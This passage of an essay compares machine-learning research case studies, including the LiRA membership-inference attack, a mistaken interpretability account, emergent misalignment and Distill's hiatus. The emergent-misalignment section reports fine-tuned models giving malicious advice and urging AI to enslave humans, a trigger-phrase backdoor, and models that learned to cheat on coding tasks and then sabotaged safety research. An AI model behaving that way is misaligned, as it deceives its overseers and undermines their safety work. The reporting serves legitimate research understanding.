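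Many earlier papers measured attacks by their average accuracy. Suppose one attack identifies a thousandth of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first seriously violates anybody's privacy. Carlini and colleagues proposed counting how many members an attack identifies when it wrongly flags very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. They tested a simple attack that flags records on which the model's error is unusually small. Its average accuracy was about 60%, but it identified no members at that false-positive rate.

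They also introduced their own attack, LiRA, which takes four steps:

1. Train many "shadow" models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without.
2. Note each shadow model's confidence p in the correct answer for that record, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that saw the record and another to those that didn't.
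4. Convert the target model's confidence in the same way, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio suggests that the record was in the training data.

LiRA identified 8.4% of members in a standard set of small images at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack. Its lead in average accuracy, the old measure, was much smaller (63.8% against 60.3%) and would have looked like a routine improvement.

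Carlini says he read some early papers on membership inference, thought the idea was good but the methods made no sense, and left the subject alone. Later he saw a paper that suggested a sensible approach. He developed his own attack before studying other people's work, so that he wouldn't absorb their assumptions, and then read the literature closely so that his argument would address it. He wanted to change how the field studied the problem, and says he spent much more time than usual on the writing. He thinks people cite the paper so often because it explained membership inference better than anyone had before, and that the exact method "no longer really matters".

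This is the clearest testimony in the five cases that extra writing paid off, but it is one author's explanation of a success, given years later, with no figure for the hours spent. The team also put a great deal of effort into experiments. They re-tested eight earlier attacks under the new measure and used 256 shadow models on most of their datasets. The small-image models took six minutes each to train, so 256 of them required about 26 hours of computing. The argument about scoring would have been only an opinion without the re-tests, which showed that several attacks with respectable average accuracy failed under the new measure.

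Later research only partly supports Carlini's modest view of the method. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) introduced RMIA in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. This attack also compares the record with many others from the same population. With one or two reference models, it identified two to four times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. They report that it beat LiRA at every budget. But *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) tested both attacks on models adapted from existing ones, and RMIA did no better than LiRA with either small or large amounts of data.

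Researchers therefore still use LiRA as a reference. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls it the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability, although its dozens of shadow models require too much compute for many large systems. Other methods have outperformed it when compute is limited, but they haven't replaced it. Some of the paper's citations must come from people who need the method, however well the paper explains it.

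The change in scoring is better evidence that the writing mattered, because researchers can download an attack without understanding it but have to be persuaded to change what counts as success. In September 2026, *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* presented another new attack, and its headline result was a gain of over 25% in members caught at low false-positive rates. Zarifzadeh and colleagues had also stressed low false-positive rates while arguing against LiRA. Clear prose plausibly helped persuade researchers to make the change, along with the re-tests, the released code and a team mostly at Google.

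Even the better measure can mislead. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that earlier evaluations often overstated LiRA's power, partly because they assumed that half the records under test were members. If one in a hundred were members, a true-positive rate of 8.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 46% of LiRA's positive answers were correct. Our lie detector's false alarms involve the same base-rate problem.

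### "A Toy Model of Universality" and the test it lacked

The mistaken prediction that Nanda describes in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* comes from *A Toy Model of Universality*, which Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda posted in February 2023. Chan is the LawrenceC who later advised junior researchers to ask "why" one more time.

The authors trained small networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two things of a kind into a third. For example, there are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives a third. The network is given two rearrangements and has to name the result, so there are 14,400 possible questions. It is trained on only some of the answers but eventually gets the rest right too. The authors wanted to know how, and whether different networks learn the same method.

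Their proposed answer was elegant. Mathematicians can assign a matrix, a grid of numbers, to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Such an assignment is called a representation. The authors proposed that the network converts its inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

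where tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the correct answer. The authors found traces of these matrices in the network's weights, its internal activity and its outputs. They concluded that different networks use the same general algorithm but differ in which representations they learn.

In December 2023, ten months later, Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu, Honglu Fan and Stella Biderman described a different mechanism in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3. If the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position k, and the second moves whatever is in position k to position 3, then together they move object 1 to position 3. A network can run many checks like this and add up the results until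 only one answer fits, without having to multiply whole matrices.

Both accounts fit much of the same evidence. A five-by-five matrix can represent a rearrangement of five objects, with a 1 wherever an object in one position moves to another and 0s everywhere else. The answer to "does object 1 move to position 3?" is one entry in that matrix. A researcher who looks for the matrices will therefore find them in a network that only checks single entries. The original authors had also removed parts of the network to see whether it still worked, but removing these entries would damage a network that used either method.

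One more experiment might have distinguished the coset account from the matrix account. The authors could have taken a single unit in the network, sorted the 120 rearrangements into sets of 24 by where they send one object, and checked whether the unit treated all the rearrangements in a set alike. The coset account predicts that many units will, while the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. The check would have taken minutes of computing on a network they had already trained. This is an inference from the later paper, and its weakness is that the authors would have needed to think of cosets first.

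An explanation can be tested more strictly without a rival theory. In October 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross published *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, which drew on both earlier accounts and found further structure that neither had described. They turned their explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object problem, the guarantee was at least 95%. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The 2023 authors could have checked how much accuracy their own account guaranteed, and taken a poor result as a warning that something was missing. But developing such a test was a research project in itself and might have delayed their paper by months.

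The networks were tiny, so compute didn't limit the authors, and another week of polishing the write-up would not have exposed the error. They needed an experiment whose result would differ if they were wrong. Their clear statement of the algorithm did help later, because it gave Stander and colleagues a specific claim to test.

### Emergent misalignment and the groups that followed

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and six colleagues posted *Emergent Misalignment* on 24 February 2025. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. The trained model did the same, as expected, but it also produced malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code. On a chosen set of open-ended questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned.

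Some of the same researchers had used insecure code a month earlier, in a paper on whether models can describe their own learned habits. The broader effect surprised them. Before releasing the finding, they asked other researchers to rate how surprising different possible results would be, to guard against people later saying they had expected it.

The release was early only in that it lacked an explanation for the misalignment. The authors had already run the controls that a sceptic would ask for first. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned. So did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. The authors also showed that the model trained on insecure code behaved differently from a jailbroken one, and that they could hide the misalignment behind a trigger phrase.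 They said that a full explanation remained a challenge for future work, and they released their data and code.

Other groups published follow-up experiments within four months. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, including Nanda, posted *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters. Researchers could therefore study the problem with much less computing power, even a single graphics chip.

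The same month, OpenAI researchers studied the misalignment by looking inside GPT-4o, which Betley and colleagues could only train and question through a paid service. They found internal features resembling personas, including a "toxic" one that strongly predicted the misalignment. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, and found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks in realistic training also began to misbehave more broadly, in some cases by sabotaging safety research.

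*Nature* published the original work in January 2026, almost eleven months after the preprint. If the authors had waited for the journal, these follow-ups would all have started later or without the original data. Holding the paper back to find the cause themselves would have meant trying to explain a model whose internals they couldn't inspect. The dates and the differences in access are documented, but the claim that the early release caused the follow-ups is an inference. It is a strong one for papers that reused the original questions and datasets, though OpenAI or Anthropic might still have found the effect independently.

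For our researchers, the nearest equivalent is the failure on model C. Suppose they have checked that it is real and that answer length doesn't explain it, but they can't see the model's training data. The company that built C can see that data, so publishing the failure with the test set may bring an explanation sooner than another month of guessing would.

### Distill and the cost of exceptional explanation

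*Distill*, the online journal that published "Research Debt", opened in March 2017. Its editors wanted machine learning articles that explained ideas exceptionally well, often with diagrams that readers could manipulate. Much of the interpretability research that followed built on its articles about how image networks represent images.

In *Distill Hiatus*, published on 2 July 2021, the editors announced a year's break that they said might be indefinite. The journal has not resumed publication. The editors wrote that for some early articles they had put in more than 50 hours each, helping with diagrams, prose and the order of ideas. They compared this to the effort of writing a short article of their own. They had reduced the effort over time, but each article still took a lot of work, and all the editors were volunteers with other jobs.

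Fifty hours is about eight times what Feld's two professional editors spent on each economics paper, and those fifty hours came on top of the author's own work. They would take up 29% of the 173 writing hours that the formula gives a twelve-week project. By the reckoning in "Research Debt", a popular article could still save its readers at least that much time in total, but the editors who spent the fifty hours did not get them back. They wrote that they constantly felt they were falling short of their own standards and that the team had struggled with burnout.

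Besides being burned out, *Distill*'s editors stopped because they had come to doubt that a journal was the right way to produce such articles. Mentoring authors conflicted with judging their submissions, and the best time to give advice was long before an article was finished. They also thought many authors would lose little by publishing on their own websites. Chris Olah, one of the founders, did roughly that from December 2021, when his team at Anthropic began publishing its interpretability work on its own site in a format much like *Distill*'s.

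The editors describe the labour and the strain, but their account can't show whether the 50th hour on an article helped readers as much as the fifth, because nobody tested versions of the same article with different amounts of editing. It also can't show that a lower standard would have kept the journal running. Articles that took ten hours of editing might have been easier to sustain, but they might also have been too ordinary to attract volunteers.

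### How the five compare

The entries under "main constraint" are inferences, except in the case of *Distill*, where the editors named the constraint themselves.

| Project | Main constraint | Main readers | Notable effort | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Time before a conference deadline | Interpretability researchers, then hobbyists who modify open models | A quick post, then comparisons and capability tests | Wide use; later work found more than one direction |
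| Membership inference | Readers' willingness to change how they scored attacks | Privacy researchers | Unusually long writing, and re-tests of eight attacks | The new scoring lasted; rivals beat the method on small budgets |
| Universality | A test that could separate two explanations | Interpretability researchers | An elegant theory with several kinds of supporting evidence | A different mechanism within ten months |
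| Emergent misalignment | Access to the inside of the model | Alignment researchers, including those at AI companies | Controls before release, with the cause left open | Cheaper versions and internal explanations within four months |
| *Distill* | Volunteer editors' time | Anyone learning the subject | Up to 50 hours or more of editing for some articles | Lasting articles, then a hiatus |

Carlini's team had the clearest reason to spend extra time on prose, because they were asking readers to abandon a habit. Betley's team needed less of that persuasion, since a model that recommends enslaving humans gets attention by itself, but they did need controls to rule out mundane explanations. Arditi's team published in two steps and got some of the benefits of both speed and thoroughness, because their post already contained the main experiment. Their earlier post, from December 2023, had only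 the unfinished refusal circuit and gave outsiders much less to use.

The universality paper fits least well into a choice between writing and experiments. Twice as many hours on either could still have left the mistake undetected if the extra experiments had been of the same kind. Similarly, the later correction to the refusal paper came from asking about a new kind of refusal rather than from repeating the original test on a fourteenth model.

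All five cases were chosen because people still talk about them, which makes them a poor sample. For every early post that other groups built on within weeks, there may be dozens that drew only a few comments. Some researchers must also have spent months writing up a result clearly, only for almost nobody to read it. Nobody writes retrospectives about the many papers Carlini abandoned. Even the universality paper is an unusually visible failure, since most mistaken explanations never attract a team willing to spend months checking them.

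Success also affects how authors remember their projects. Carlini explained his paper's influence after seeing the citations, and Nanda was surprised that the refusal paper caught on and then worked out why. Both explanations are plausible, but either man might have explained a different outcome just as plausibly.

These histories can show that a particular experiment was missing or that a release came before a follow-up, but not how much a paper would have lost if its authors had moved 40 hours from one activity to the other. Nobody tried the alternative in any of these cases. There is no second membership inference paper with the same attack and ordinary prose, and no version of the refusal project in which the authors skipped the forum post and spent April on other kinds of refusal.
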